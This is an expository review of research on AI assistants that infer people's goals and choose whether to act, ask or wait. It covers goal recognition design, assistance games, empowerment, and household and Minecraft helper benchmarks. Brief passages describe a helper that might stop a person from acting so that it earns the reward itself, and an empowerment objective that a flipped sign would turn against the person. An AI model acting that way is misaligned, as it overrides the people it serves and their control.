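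Those models are old, but newer ones have a related problem. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested four frontier models in November 2026 on 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers. Each model receives outdated records, and an "operator" knows the missing facts. Only some of these facts change the best plan, though the others sound just as important. In one task, both drivers have to be back earlier than the records show, but only one of the new times affects the best routes. In another, two ingredients for sweets have new prices that both lower the profit, but only one changes the best recipe.

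The models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't, so their questions favored the relevant facts only slightly. Between 58% and 98% of their first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all the facts from the start. On large tasks, asking more questions didn't make the first plan workable.

This test is harder than many real conversations because its rules let the operator answer only questions about specific things. "Any other constraints?" gets no useful reply, whereas a real dispatcher would probably mention the driver who has to leave early. But real people can be less forthcoming in other ways. When 19 participants played the operator in 79 sessions, their replies after a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it 43% of the time, compared with 7% for a simulated operator. An assistant tested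 only with simulated users may therefore rely too much on a single answer.

### Rearranging the room

A designer can also change the setting so that people reveal their goals sooner. Keren, Gal and Karpas introduced this approach in 2014 and survey it in *Goal Recognition Design*. Their example is an airport hall with domestic gates on one side and international gates on the other. Passengers can walk four steps straight ahead before they have to turn, and until then nobody can tell which gates they want.

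They measure a setting by its worst-case distinctiveness, the length of the longest path that a person can follow without revealing their goal. In the hall, this is 4. A fountain just inside the entrance reduces it to 0 by making everyone turn immediately, without lengthening the shortest route to either side. The program searches the permitted modifications for such changes, often with a limit on their number or cost.

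In the kitchen, the right cupboard holds both coffee and pasta, so opening it doesn't reveal which one a person wants. If someone moves the pasta to a third cupboard, the first door an efficient person opens will show their goal. Keren and colleagues suggest moving furniture in the home of a person with a disability so that an assistant can tell earlier when the person is heading for a hot oven.

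The original method assumes that people take optimal routes. If a passenger may take up to four unnecessary steps, they can walk most of the way to the international gates before turning back to the domestic ones. The fountain is then too small a barrier, and the hall needs a longer one.

Changes like these have to be in place before the person arrives, whereas in *Active Goal Recognition Design* (Gall, Ruml and Keren, 2021) the observer can make them while the person is moving. In the paper's example, a toddler in a playground runs towards a sand pit and a tall slide that lie in the same direction. If a carer steps into the path, the child has to go left or right, and the carer can tell from the turn, in time, whether to intervene.

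Timing matters much more here. The carer may not be able to reach the best place to block before the child does, in which case a spot further along is better. How much of the plan remains also matters. Learning a goal after three steps is useless if the goal takes three steps to reach, but leaves plenty of time if it takes 30. Gall and colleagues therefore prefer to minimize the fraction of the plan that the person has completed when the goal becomes clear. They criticize Shvo and McIlraith's method for ignoring the time the observer needs and for ruling out two distant goals rather than identifying one that the actor is about to reach.

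Their algorithm considers every sequence of interventions and responses, taking the observer's best intervention at each step and averaging over the person's possible moves. This guarantees the best result, but the running time grows exponentially with the number of steps ahead, and the experiments went no further than five.

### People who notice the observer

The tests of moving and intervening observers used simulated actors, mostly on grids, who were unaware of the observer or ignored it. Zhang and colleagues' prediction step relies on the person not reacting to the observer, because it predicts their next position only from their present position and goal. But people are less likely to ignore an observer the more it moves around to learn about them. If a robot comes to the kitchen door for a better view and the person steps aside to let it in, the program will treat the sidestep as evidence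 about what they want to cook.

Some people will also mind being watched. Keren and colleagues note that a person who wants privacy can use the same calculations in reverse to find a route that keeps their goal ambiguous for as long as possible, though at home they would more likely close the door. A cooperative person can instead reveal their goal early, which makes much of the watching unnecessary.

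Questions also have side effects. Mirsky and colleagues warn that interrupting students may disrupt their learning. Kobalczyk and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes answer wrongly or don't know, but treat this as random noise and leave it out of their model. A question can also change the goal it asks about. Someone who came into the kitchen for water may decide they want tea when the assistant asks if they would like some. The assistant will then be right about what they want, but that isn't evidence that it could have inferred the goal without asking.

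## Deciding what help to give, and when

Knowing what someone wants doesn't settle what to do for them. They may be able to get it easily without help, or may prefer to do it themselves. Lee (2026), in *Proactive Computing*, argues that prediction alone doesn't make a system proactive, and that the harder problem is deciding whether, when and how to act.

### From a goal to a need

Suppose the person in the kitchen wants tea. They still have to take out the tea, fill the kettle, boil the water and pour it. Taking out the tea takes seconds, but boiling the water takes three minutes, so an assistant that starts the kettle early saves them most of the wait. If the tea has run out, the plan can't work, and the most useful help is to tell them.

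An assistant can find such needs by predicting the remaining steps and looking for those that are impossible or costly for the person. Allen and Perrault's railway clerk looked for impossible ones. Costly ones probably matter more at home, where most people can do almost everything themselves. For a given goal G, the benefit of a piece of help is the effort it saves:

saving(help, G) = cost of finishing G alone − cost of finishing G with the help

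People leave some needs out of a request because they take them for granted. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) looks for these needs among "bottleneck states", which are like landmarks but depend on how the person understands the task. Someone who asks for tea may assume it will come in a clean mug because every mug they know about is clean, while the assistant also knows about a dirty one in the sink. The method tests whether a state is a bottleneck by penalizing plans that pass through it and checking whether any plan can avoid it. The person may not care about every bottleneck, so the assistant also has to plan which ones to ask about.

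### Acting, asking or waiting

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, compares the possible responses by their expected utility, which is the average of their payoffs weighted by probability. For an action A and a goal G that has probability p:

expected utility of A = p × u(A, G) + (1 − p) × u(A, not G)

Suppose that setting out the tea is worth +2 if the person wants tea and −5 if they don't. Asking "Tea?" is worth +1 if they want it, since they still have to answer, and −1 if they don't. Waiting is worth 0 either way. Then:

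- Setting out the tea is worth 2p − 5(1 − p) = 7p − 5.
- Asking is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.
- Waiting is worth 0.

Asking is better than waiting when 2p − 1 is positive, which means p is above 0.5. Acting is better than asking when 7p − 5 is greater than 2p − 1, which means p is above 0.8.

When the person opened the left cupboard, the probability of tea came to 0.83 with β at 1 and 0.64 with β at 0.5.

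| Probability of tea | Set out the tea | Ask | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0 |
| 0.64 | −0.52 | 0.28 | 0 |

So the assistant should act in the first case and ask in the second.

The thresholds depend on the payoffs. If the person is concentrating on something else and unwanted tea has a payoff of -8 instead of -5, acting beats asking only above 0.875, so 0.83 is no longer enough. If they are in a hurry and waiting has a payoff of -1 when they want tea, asking becomes worthwhile above 0.33. If an unwanted question has a payoff of -4, asking is never the best choice, and the assistant should go straight from waiting to acting at 0.71.

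Horvitz applied this reasoning in LookOut, a program that watched people read email in Microsoft Outlook. It estimated the probability that a person would want their calendar after reading a message, then opened the calendar, offered to, or did nothing. Users could enter their own payoffs or just set the two thresholds between these actions. Setting a threshold implies a judgment about payoffs, even if the user hasn't thought about them. For example, someone who wants a program to act only when it is at least 95% sure, and otherwise to wait, is treating a mistake as 19 times as bad as the help is good.

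LookOut also had to time its offers, since an offer would distract someone who was still reading. Horvitz measured how long people spent on a message before they opened the calendar themselves. The time rose with the length of the message and then levelled off, and LookOut delayed its offers to match.

### Helping before the goal is clear

In the doubtful case, tea has a probability of 0.64, coffee 0.24 and pasta 0.12. Tea and coffee both need the kettle, while a pasta cook fills a pan from the tap, so the probability that the person needs the kettle is 0.88. If filling the kettle has the same payoffs as setting out the tea, its expected value is 7 × 0.88 − 5 = 1.16, far more than the 0.28 from asking about tea. The assistant should therefore fill the kettle without asking. By the time the water boils, the person will probably have taken out the tea or the coffee.

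One of Horvitz's principles is that an uncertain system should prefer "doing less" and doing it correctly. When LookOut detected that a message was about a meeting but could not determine the day, it showed the most likely week and left the rest to the user.

Helping with the most likely goal can also make other goals harder to reach. In the game of doors, keys and gems, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared two rules for choosing how to help. CLIPS's usual rule chooses what is best on average across all the goals, weighted by their probabilities. The other draws a goal at random according to those probabilities and follows the best plan for it. When the best plan for the most likely goal would put another gem out of reach, averaging kept both gems within reach. But averaging relies on the probabilities being right. In the one game problem where CLIPS inferred the wrong goal, averaging failed,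 while drawing a goal at random sometimes helped.

### When the decision can wait

The thresholds apply to a single choice, but the assistant can also wait and decide later. A person who has opened a cupboard will soon take something out, which reveals far more about their goal than the open door. With a 0.83 probability that the person wants tea, setting it out now is worth 0.81. If the assistant waits until it knows the goal for certain, it can set out the tea only when the person wants it, which is worth 0.83 × 2 = 1.66. Waiting is therefore better unless the delay reduces that value by more than 0.85. It may well do so, because the person's next move could be to take out the tea themselves, and then they no longer need the help.

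To weigh help now against help later, an assistant needs a model of the whole sequence of actions. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) use a hidden-goal Markov decision process, which is a POMDP in which the assistant sees everything except the person's goal. The person draws a goal at the start and keeps it. The two then take turns, and the assistant can always choose to do nothing. The model includes the probability of each action the person might take under each goal, and the assistant tries to maximize total reward as the person would count it.

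Finding the best policy for such a model is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. This holds even if every action has a predictable effect, because the person's choices can supply all the randomness. But the proof uses people whose actions reveal practically nothing about their goal until the end. Fern and colleagues consider such cases unrealistic, and most people making tea, for example, reveal their goal earlier.

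They therefore studied an easier version, in which the assistant offers to help with one action before each of the person's moves. The person accepts if the action suits their goal, and loses nothing by ignoring the offer. A simple rule works well in this version. The assistant considers only the goals that fit everything the person has done so far, adds up the prior probabilities of those that each action suits, and offers the action with the highest total.

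Each time the person turns down an offer and does something else, the goals that remain have at most half the prior probability they had before. After n mistakes, that total is at most 1/2ⁿ. The true goal is always among them, so:

number of mistakes ≤ log₂(1 / prior probability of the true goal)

With the kitchen's priors of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the assistant makes at most one mistake if the person wants tea or coffee, and at most two if they want pasta. With 1,000 equally likely goals, it makes at most nine. The guarantee holds only if everything the person does suits their goal. If they open the wrong cupboard once, the rule can permanently discard the true goal.

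For practical use, Fern and colleagues tracked the probability of each goal and chose the action with the best average value across them. They tested this with 12 computer science students in two games. In one, the player walked through a grid to collect wood, food or gold while the assistant opened doors. The assistant reduced the number of actions by 51% to 55%. Opening doors at random would have reduced it by 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have reduced it by 78%.

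In the cooking game, players made one of eight dishes. A version of the assistant that tended to wait until one dish was much more likely than the rest reduced players' actions by 54%, while a version that stepped in sooner reduced them by 64%. A longer search through possible futures added little in simulations of this game. In the door game, it raised the saving from 54% to 62%, but each decision took 2.6 seconds instead of 0.03.

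### Steering a robot arm towards several objects at once

People may not like help even when it saves them effort. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) studied people who steer a robot arm with joysticks while software adjusts the arm's movements. Many earlier systems predicted which object the person was most likely to want and helped more as the prediction became more certain, so they gave little or no help while the goal was unclear.

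Javdani and colleagues chose each movement by the same kind of average that Fern and colleagues used:

cost(movement) = sum over goals of P(goal) × cost of reaching the goal after the movement

They also penalized the robot for departing from the joystick command. Suppose a cup and a canteen stand some way ahead, one to the left and one to the right. Moving forward brings the robot's hand closer to both, so the robot moves forward even if the person is equally likely to want either one. Once the hand is directly between them, no movement helps with both, and the robot leaves the choice to the person.

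The method is called hindsight optimization because it evaluates each movement as if the robot would know the goal immediately afterwards. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), a longer account of the work, notes that this is the best possible case, so the method underestimates the true cost. The robot also never asks about the goal, because a question adds to the cost and the method assumes the answer will arrive anyway. That assumption is reasonable for a joystick, which supplies new evidence all the time, but less so when the evidence pauses, as when a person opens a cupboard and then stops to answer the phone.

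Ten people who had worked with robots but had never used this system picked up three objects with each method. With hindsight optimization, they were significantly faster and used the joysticks significantly less. They knew they were faster, but still tended to prefer the simpler method. Their average rating was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the simpler method) to 7 (strongly prefer hindsight optimization), though with so few people this was not significantly different from a neutral 4.

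Many users felt less in control, and one disliked feeling that the robot had a mind of its own. Some who preferred the new method let the robot do most of the work and only corrected it, while those who preferred the old method often pushed against the robot. For the second group, the penalty for departing from the user's command was evidently too small or measured the wrong thing. Javdani and colleagues suggest learning a separate cost function for each user.

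### What an assistance game adds

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the person as a second decision-maker, whereas the models above treat the person as part of the environment that the assistant has to predict. Researchers now call this setup an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. Both know the prior probability of each value of θ, and each sees what the other does.

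The robot's only goal in this game is to help the human get what they want. If it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it tries to get coffee for them rather than to have coffee itself. The human also has a reason to teach the robot, because whatever it learns improves the reward they share.

In one example, a person wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

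Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Working alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But the robot would take two staples as a sign that it should make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02 on their own items, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

In general, two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), two paperclips followed by 90 more are worth 92θ, and the even mixture is worth 51. The person should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. Someone who ignored the robot would do this only if θ were exactly 0.5. An observer that assumes people act as if they were alone will therefore misread anyone who is trying to help it.

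Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best pair of strategies can be found by solving a single POMDP, and that the robot needs to remember only the current state and its beliefs about θ. That POMDP has a huge number of actions, because each one specifies what the human would do for every possible θ. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) use the fact that the human already knows θ to reduce the computation exponentially. Their method also works for people who are not perfectly rational.

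An optimal pair of strategies for a human and a robot is only useful if both follow it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the robot's interpretation of an action depends on what the human might have done under other goals, so the same action can mean different things coming from different people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that nobody can program a person to follow an agreed strategy. Milli and Dragan found that a robot loses more by wrongly expecting teaching than by failing to expect it, which suggests initially assuming that people are acting normally rather than teaching. The assistance game still usefully defines what the assistant should aim for, and researchers have since trained assistants on it directly, as in AssistanceZero.

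### Giving people more options instead of guessing

An assistant can also help without inferring the person's goal. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposes that an assistant should increase a person's "empowerment", their ability to affect what happens around them. If a hallway is full of heavy boxes, a robot using this approach would move the boxes so the person can go where they like, instead of carrying them to the room it thinks they want.

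When actions have predictable effects, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different situations the person can bring about within a given time. If moving the boxes raises the number of rooms within reach from four to eight, empowerment rises from 2 bits to 3. In one of the paper's examples, one of four doors is too small for the person and two others lead to the same place, so a robot can help as much by opening two doors as by opening all four.

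The researchers compared this method with goal inference in a simulated grid where blocks trap a person. The assistant can move the blocks but can't see the goal. The table shows results for a person in the centre with a block on each side. The average step counts exclude failures.

| Assistant | Reached the goal | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the true one | 100% | 2.6 |
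| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Treats every square as a possible goal | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference is better when the list of goals is short and correct. When it fails, the assistant has usually placed a block on the true goal. The person then waits beside the block. This gives the assistant no new evidence, so neither moves again. Part of the problem lies in this particular method of inference, because an observer that could learn from someone standing still might have escaped the deadlock.

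Du and colleagues also had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, with a software copilot. Players landed successfully 33% of the time when the copilot's training rewarded empowerment, and 17% when it didn't. Both copilots were also rewarded for landing in the right place, so the study shows only that empowerment is useful when added to a goal. With too much weight on empowerment, the copilot kept the spacecraft hovering instead of letting the player land, because a spacecraft has more options in the air than on the ground.

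This definition counts everything a person could do, so a cook's ability to throw flour on the floor counts as much as their ability to make tea. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) instead uses "effective empowerment", which measures how much the person's actual choices affect what happens later. Suppose a person opens the left cupboard half the time and gets tea, and opens the right one the other half and gets coffee. Their choice determines the drink, so their effective empowerment is 1 bit. If the assistant always makes tea before they choose, their choice has no effect and their effective empowerment is 0.

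The paper proves that increasing effective empowerment raises a lower bound on people's average reward. The proof assumes that every situation is reachable, the assistant looks far enough ahead, and people's possible objectives are spread evenly over all situations. In a kitchen, objectives are not spread evenly, so a prior is very useful there.

The method did well in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The scores below are for three kitchen layouts, with a simulated partner trained to imitate people.

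| Assistant | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective empowerment | 72.0 | 8.4 | 91.3 |
| Infers the reward | 60.3 | 6.0 | 39.2 |
| Du and colleagues' method | 36.7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Acts at random | 59.4 | 6.0 | 69.3 |

The assistant that infers the reward barely matched random behaviour in two of the layouts and did much worse in the third. It was clearly a poor example of an assistant that infers rewards, so these results don't show that empowerment would beat an observer with a good list of dishes. The researchers didn't test the method with real people.

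*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to programming, where a language model often starts with a helpful suggestion but goes on to write the wrong function. Its method trains the assistant to give the programmer's actions more influence over the result, and requires neither knowledge of the programmer's intention nor human feedback. On this view, a coding assistant should write the part that hardly depends on what the programmer wants and leave the real choices to them.

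The main objection to empowerment is that people often want to give up options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that decides to have a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. An assistant that protected their options would get in the way. The paper also warns that a designer has to choose whose empowerment to increase. In a home, for example, giving one resident more control over the thermostat gives the others less. Another danger the paper raises is that reversing one sign in the program would make it reduce someone's power instead of increasing it.

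The two approaches can work together. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) considers an assistant that will learn the person's true objective at some later time. Until then, it should balance progress on its current best guess against keeping other objectives achievable. Once it knows what the person wants, it no longer has this reason to protect other options, so if the person has clearly chosen tea, the assistant has no reason to save the last of the milk for coffee.

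### Whether an inferred goal gives permission

Someone who wants tea doesn't necessarily want the assistant to make it. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure that a person wants tea, and 70% of people who want tea would welcome help. The probability that the help is welcome is 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67. With the earlier payoffs, the assistant should ask, even though its confidence in the goal is well above the threshold for acting. Better goal inference couldn't raise the probability above 0.7, so the assistant would have to learn when this person likes to be helped.

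Some actions, such as reading a person's messages or spending their money, also call for consent even if the person would be pleased with the result. Even when given an explicit instruction, an assistant can read it as permission for more than the person meant. An inferred goal is weaker evidence of permission than an instruction.

One reply is to favour actions that are easy to reverse. If the penalty for unwanted tea is 1 instead of 5, because the person can push it aside, setting it out is worth 3p − 1. That is always better than asking, and better than waiting once p is above 0.33. If the penalty is 20, perhaps because the assistant has to open an expensive sealed tin, acting is better than asking only when p is above 0.95. But even an easy reversal takes attention, and a string of small corrections can be more tiring than one question. Some actions that look harmless can't be reversed,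 such as telling the rest of the household about the surprise cake.

A more direct way to get permission is to ask for confirmation. LookOut, for example, could offer to make an appointment and wait for an answer. It waited longer if the person probably wanted the service. If no answer came, it treated that as a no, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. A person can also give permission in advance, as LookOut's users did when they set its thresholds, so they don't have to answer the same question every day.

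Fern and colleagues let their kitchen assistant fetch, mix and heat ingredients but not pour them into the bowl, because nobody can undo pouring. An assistant that instead faces a high penalty for mistakes, say 20, will still pour once it is more than 95% sure, and an overconfident one will reach that point too easily. A ban holds however confident the assistant is, though people then have to do all the pouring themselves.

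## Tests with helpers in homes, robots and games

A helper can infer the right goal and still be useless, for example because the person has already finished the task. Researchers therefore also test complete systems, which have to infer a goal and help with it. Most of these tests take place in simulated homes or games, where a program plays the person. Several then replace the program with a small number of real people.

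### From one demonstration to a new home

*Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2021) is a two-stage test. The helper first watches a simulated resident do a household task once, then does the same task with the resident in a different apartment. A goal is a list of two to eight facts, such as two plates and one wine glass being on the dinner table. The helper receives a list of the objects in view, so it doesn't have to interpret images.

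A neural network trained on 1,011 tasks infers the resident's goal from the demonstration. For each of 30 kinds of fact, it predicts how many facts of that kind the resident wants to be true. On 100 new tasks, 85% of the facts it predicted were right (precision), and it found 96% of the true facts (recall). Given only the last moment of the demonstration, its precision fell to 79% and its recall to 75%.

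The researchers measured help by speedup:

speedup = steps the resident needs alone / steps needed with help − 1

The most effective helpers used a planner to choose their actions. They did much worse when a task combined two activities, such as putting away groceries and washing dishes. Precision fell to 0.68 and recall to 0.64. A speedup of 1 means that the task takes half as long, and the best helper still achieved a speedup of 0.21, which cuts a 100-step task to about 83 steps. But the resident and helper together finished only 88.6% of tasks within the time limit, compared with 95.4% for the resident alone.

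A capable helper with the wrong goal did more harm than one that acted at random. When the researchers gave the planner a random goal, it often undid the resident's work, and the two conflicted in 40% of the tasks. The helper that acted at random sometimes saved time by accident, because it opened cupboards, which showed the resident what was inside.

In the human experiments in *Watch-And-Help*, 12 people took the resident's place in 90 trials. The three helpers ranked in the same order as in the simulation. The helper with a random goal had a higher success rate with people than with the simulated resident. When people noticed that they and the helper were competing over an object, they finished the rest of the task first, whereas the simulated resident kept competing until time ran out.

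### Inferring the goal while helping

In a follow-up, Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *NOPA*, removed the demonstration. The helper starts work without knowing the goal, which is one of 661 possibilities across five kinds of task. It can see the state of the whole apartment and everything the resident does. NOPA works as follows:

1. A neural network compares the apartment at the start with the apartment now, and proposes 20 goals.
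2. A planner predicts the resident's next 15 steps for each goal.
3. When the resident acts, NOPA drops every guess whose predicted steps don't include that action. If no guesses remain, or 15 steps have passed, it draws 20 more.
4. NOPA considers each change that the remaining guesses call for, such as a plate on the table, and chooses the one with the highest value:

value = p × (steps saved) − (steps the helper needs) − (penalty for disturbing the room)

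Here p is the share of guesses that include the change. Suppose the resident would need 40 steps to get a plate onto the table and the helper would need 10, so help saves 30. If 15 of the 20 guesses include the plate, the value before the penalty is 0.75 × 30 − 10, or 12.5. If only 5 do, it is −2.5, and waiting is better. When the guesses consistently include the plates but differ on which table they belong on, NOPA can hand the plates to the resident. The penalty can also make it worthwhile to put back a fork that turns out to be unnecessary.

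A helper that knew the true goal achieved a speedup of 1.29, which would cut a 100-step task to about 44 steps. NOPA was the fastest of the helpers that didn't know the goal, ahead of one that always acted on the single most likely goal and one that made whichever change was most common across randomly chosen goals. Puig and colleagues call this last helper "empowerment" and conclude from its low speedup that a helper in a home needs to infer goals. But their helper is a loose adaptation of Du and colleagues' method, so the result is weak evidence about empowerment in general.

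Ten people then did 40 trials, some alone and some with a helper. NOPA again came first, and its speedup with people did not differ significantly from its speedup with the simulated resident.

Later systems added other abilities. The helper in *GOMA* (2024) talks to the person, for instance to share information relevant to their goal. The paper tested it with 25 simulated scenarios and 12 people. The helper in *Smart Help* (2024) infers both what a simulated person wants and what they can do, so that it can help with the step they have trouble with.

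Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, returned to NOPA's test in June 2026. They kept its method of choosing how to help but replaced its goal inference with a small language model, which writes several guesses about the goal and gives each a probability q. During training, the model earns a reward for guesses that explain what the person did:

reward = sum over guesses of q × log(P(actions | guess) × P(guess)) + entropy of the q values

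Nobody has to label the goals, because a second language model estimates both probabilities inside the logarithm. Without the prior, P(guess), the model could score well by guessing that the person wants every object in the apartment, which would make almost any action look sensible. The entropy term rewards the model for keeping several guesses open.

The table shows the speedup as a percentage, with the same helper and different sources of goal inference.

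| Source of the inferred goals | Simulated resident | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −2.2% | – |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 17.7% | 23.4% |
| MindZero (Qwen3-4B after training) | 19.1% | 19.7% |

Limiting MindZero to one guess reduced its speedup with the simulated resident to 10.3%, and removing the entropy term reduced it to 5.2%. Both results support considering several possible goals when there is little evidence. The two large models answered without extended reasoning because a helper has to respond in real time. Stronger models have appeared since.

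These percentages are not directly comparable with the much larger 1.29 for a helper that knows the goal. NOPA could see the whole apartment, while Zhang and colleagues describe their version as only partly observable.

### Building a house in Minecraft

NOPA's 661 goals are few enough to list. *AssistanceZero* has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, each a house to build in a version of the building game Minecraft. Only the person can see a plan of the house. The person and the helper can both walk around, place blocks of several types and break them, in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 positions. The pair gains a point for each correct change and loses one for each wrong change.

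The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that learns directly from the score, but the resulting helper built almost nothing. A helper that can't yet read the person's intentions mostly places wrong blocks, so early in training it learns to stop placing blocks. Rewarding the helper only for its own blocks improved the results slightly. The researchers warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the helper may benefit from preventing the person from acting so that it can do the work itself.

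AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. Its neural network makes four estimates from everything that has happened so far: which block type belongs at each position, what the person will do next, which actions look good for the helper, and how many points are still to come. A tree search uses them to look ahead:

1. Choose an action for the helper to try, favouring those that look good or that the search has rarely tried.
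2. Draw the person's next action from the network's prediction.
3. Work out the new state of the building and the expected score. If the network gives stone a probability of 0.7 at some position, placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4 points.
4. Continue until the search reaches a situation it hasn't examined. Add the network's estimate of the points still to come, and use the total to update the value of the actions that led there.

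The helper repeats this many times before each move. It practises with a simulated person, and the network learns from that person's actions, the actual state of the house, and the moves the search selected.

In the first tests, the simulated person imitated recordings of real players. The table shows averages over 1,000 attempts in houses that were not in the training data.

| Helper | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the helper |
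|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Turning the search off after training made no difference to these results, so the network had evidently learned to choose well without it.

The researchers also trained a helper to imitate an expert human helper, much as developers train chatbots on example answers. A more realistic simulated person needed 245 building actions when working alone, 241 with the imitating helper and 179 with AssistanceZero.

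Sixteen people then each built the same house five times in a study: once for practice, then alone, with the imitator, with AssistanceZero, and with an experienced human player who couldn't see the plan either. The order of the last four varied to balance out the effect of practice. People needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human.

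Participants particularly liked how the assistant responded to corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. Nobody programmed this behaviour. It arose because breaking a block is strong evidence about the plan, and the network had learned that walls are usually level.

The task is easier than the size of the goal space suggests. Houses have regular shapes, so a helper can infer much of the rest from a few blocks, and some jobs, such as digging out the foundation, require very little knowledge of the plan. The people also had a fixed plan in front of them, whereas someone building their own house might change their mind about the design.

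### Predicting a need from habit

All these helpers need to see the person do something first. In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) divide earlier robots that act without a request into two groups. One infers the person's current goal from recent actions, as NOPA does. The other learns a person's routine and predicts what they will do minutes or hours ahead.

Goal inference can only help with a task that has begun, and by the time the goal is clear there may be little left to do. It also usually doesn't account for the time of day or personal preferences. A robot with these limits can't predict that someone will make coffee at 8 a.m. until they start making it, or that they will want cream and sugar.

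Suppose a resident has made coffee at 8 a.m. on 18 of the last 20 days. A robot that knows this can give coffee a probability of 0.9 before the resident enters the kitchen. With the payoffs from the tea example, setting out the coffee has an expected value of 7 × 0.9 − 5 = 1.3, so the robot should do it. If the robot ignored the time of day and used a prior of 0.4, the expected value would be −2.2.

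The same record can also mislead. If three of the 20 days were Sundays, and both days without coffee fell on Sundays, the chance of coffee next Sunday may be closer to one in three. A routine gives no information about a guest, or about a cake that someone bakes once a year.

Early data made routines look more regular than they are. *Proactive Robot Assistance via Spatio-Temporal Object Modeling* (2022) introduced HOMER, a dataset of five simulated households with 50 days for training and 10 for testing. HOMER has only one script per activity, so a household might have cereal and milk for every breakfast. *Predicting Routine Object Usage for Proactive Robot Assistance* (2023) revised it as HOMER+, where the time of breakfast and the food vary from day to day.

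A habit can help a robot predict what a person will need even if it varies from day to day. In an example log from Patel and Chernova, the resident has cereal and coffee one morning and oatmeal and juice the next, but the bowl, the spoon and the milk come out on both days. A robot could fetch those three early and wait to fetch the rest until it sees what the person reaches for.

### When the user reacts to the robot

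Researchers usually tested habit-based robots on records of a resident's days, comparing the robot's predictions with what the resident did next. Patel and Chernova object that the resident in such a test never reacts to the robot. A real robot that puts a bowl in the wrong place changes the kitchen, the person's next action and the data it will later learn from.

They illustrate the danger with a simple model in which every mistake makes further mistakes more likely. Suppose a robot starts with a 10% chance of error at each step, and each error raises that chance by 5 percentage points. After 18 errors, the robot is wrong at every step. Their formula gives a 95% probability that it reaches that point within about 435 steps. The model is pessimistic because the robot never recovers from a mistake.

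Their own test therefore lets the simulated resident respond to the robot. It uses three households from HOMER+ and two kinds of resident. The scripted resident follows the day's plan, skips anything the robot has already done, and fetches objects from wherever the robot left them. The adaptive resident uses a language model, gpt-4o-mini, to decide whether to accept the robot's move, undo it, or take the object where it will be needed.

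Patel and Chernova also built a robot, GAP, that combines the two families. Its name stands for grounding, anticipation and planning:

1. **Grounding.** A language model reads the log of moved objects and names the goals behind them. It can revise the names, for example when someone who always ate cereal starts having oatmeal too.
2. **Anticipation.** GAP learns the usual steps for each goal. It uses a particle filter, like SIPS, to track up to three goals in progress at once, and a second network to predict which goals will come next and when.
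3. **Planning.** It proposes moves for current and future goals. It favours those that come at the right time, don't skip an earlier step, and resemble moves that the person has accepted before. If the person has just rejected a move, it holds off from repeating it.

The table compares GAP with two earlier habit-based robots, SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, and with gpt-4o-mini choosing the moves without GAP's structure. "Saved" is the number of actions the robot spared the resident, minus those the resident took to undo its moves. "Disrupted" is the number of actions the resident still had to take, but with an object in an unexpected place. The table gives both as percentages of the actions the resident would have taken alone.

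| Robot | Scripted: saved | Scripted: disrupted | Adaptive: saved | Adaptive: disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 16.6% | 11.8% | 2.1% | 18.1% |
| STREAK | 20.3% | 48.3% | −159.9% | 10.6% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 19.5% | 25.2% | −174.5% | 62.1% |
| GAP | 30.8% | 10.1% | 17.7% | 11.7% |
| Knows the resident's future moves | 51.3% | 8.8% | 44.4% | 8.2% |

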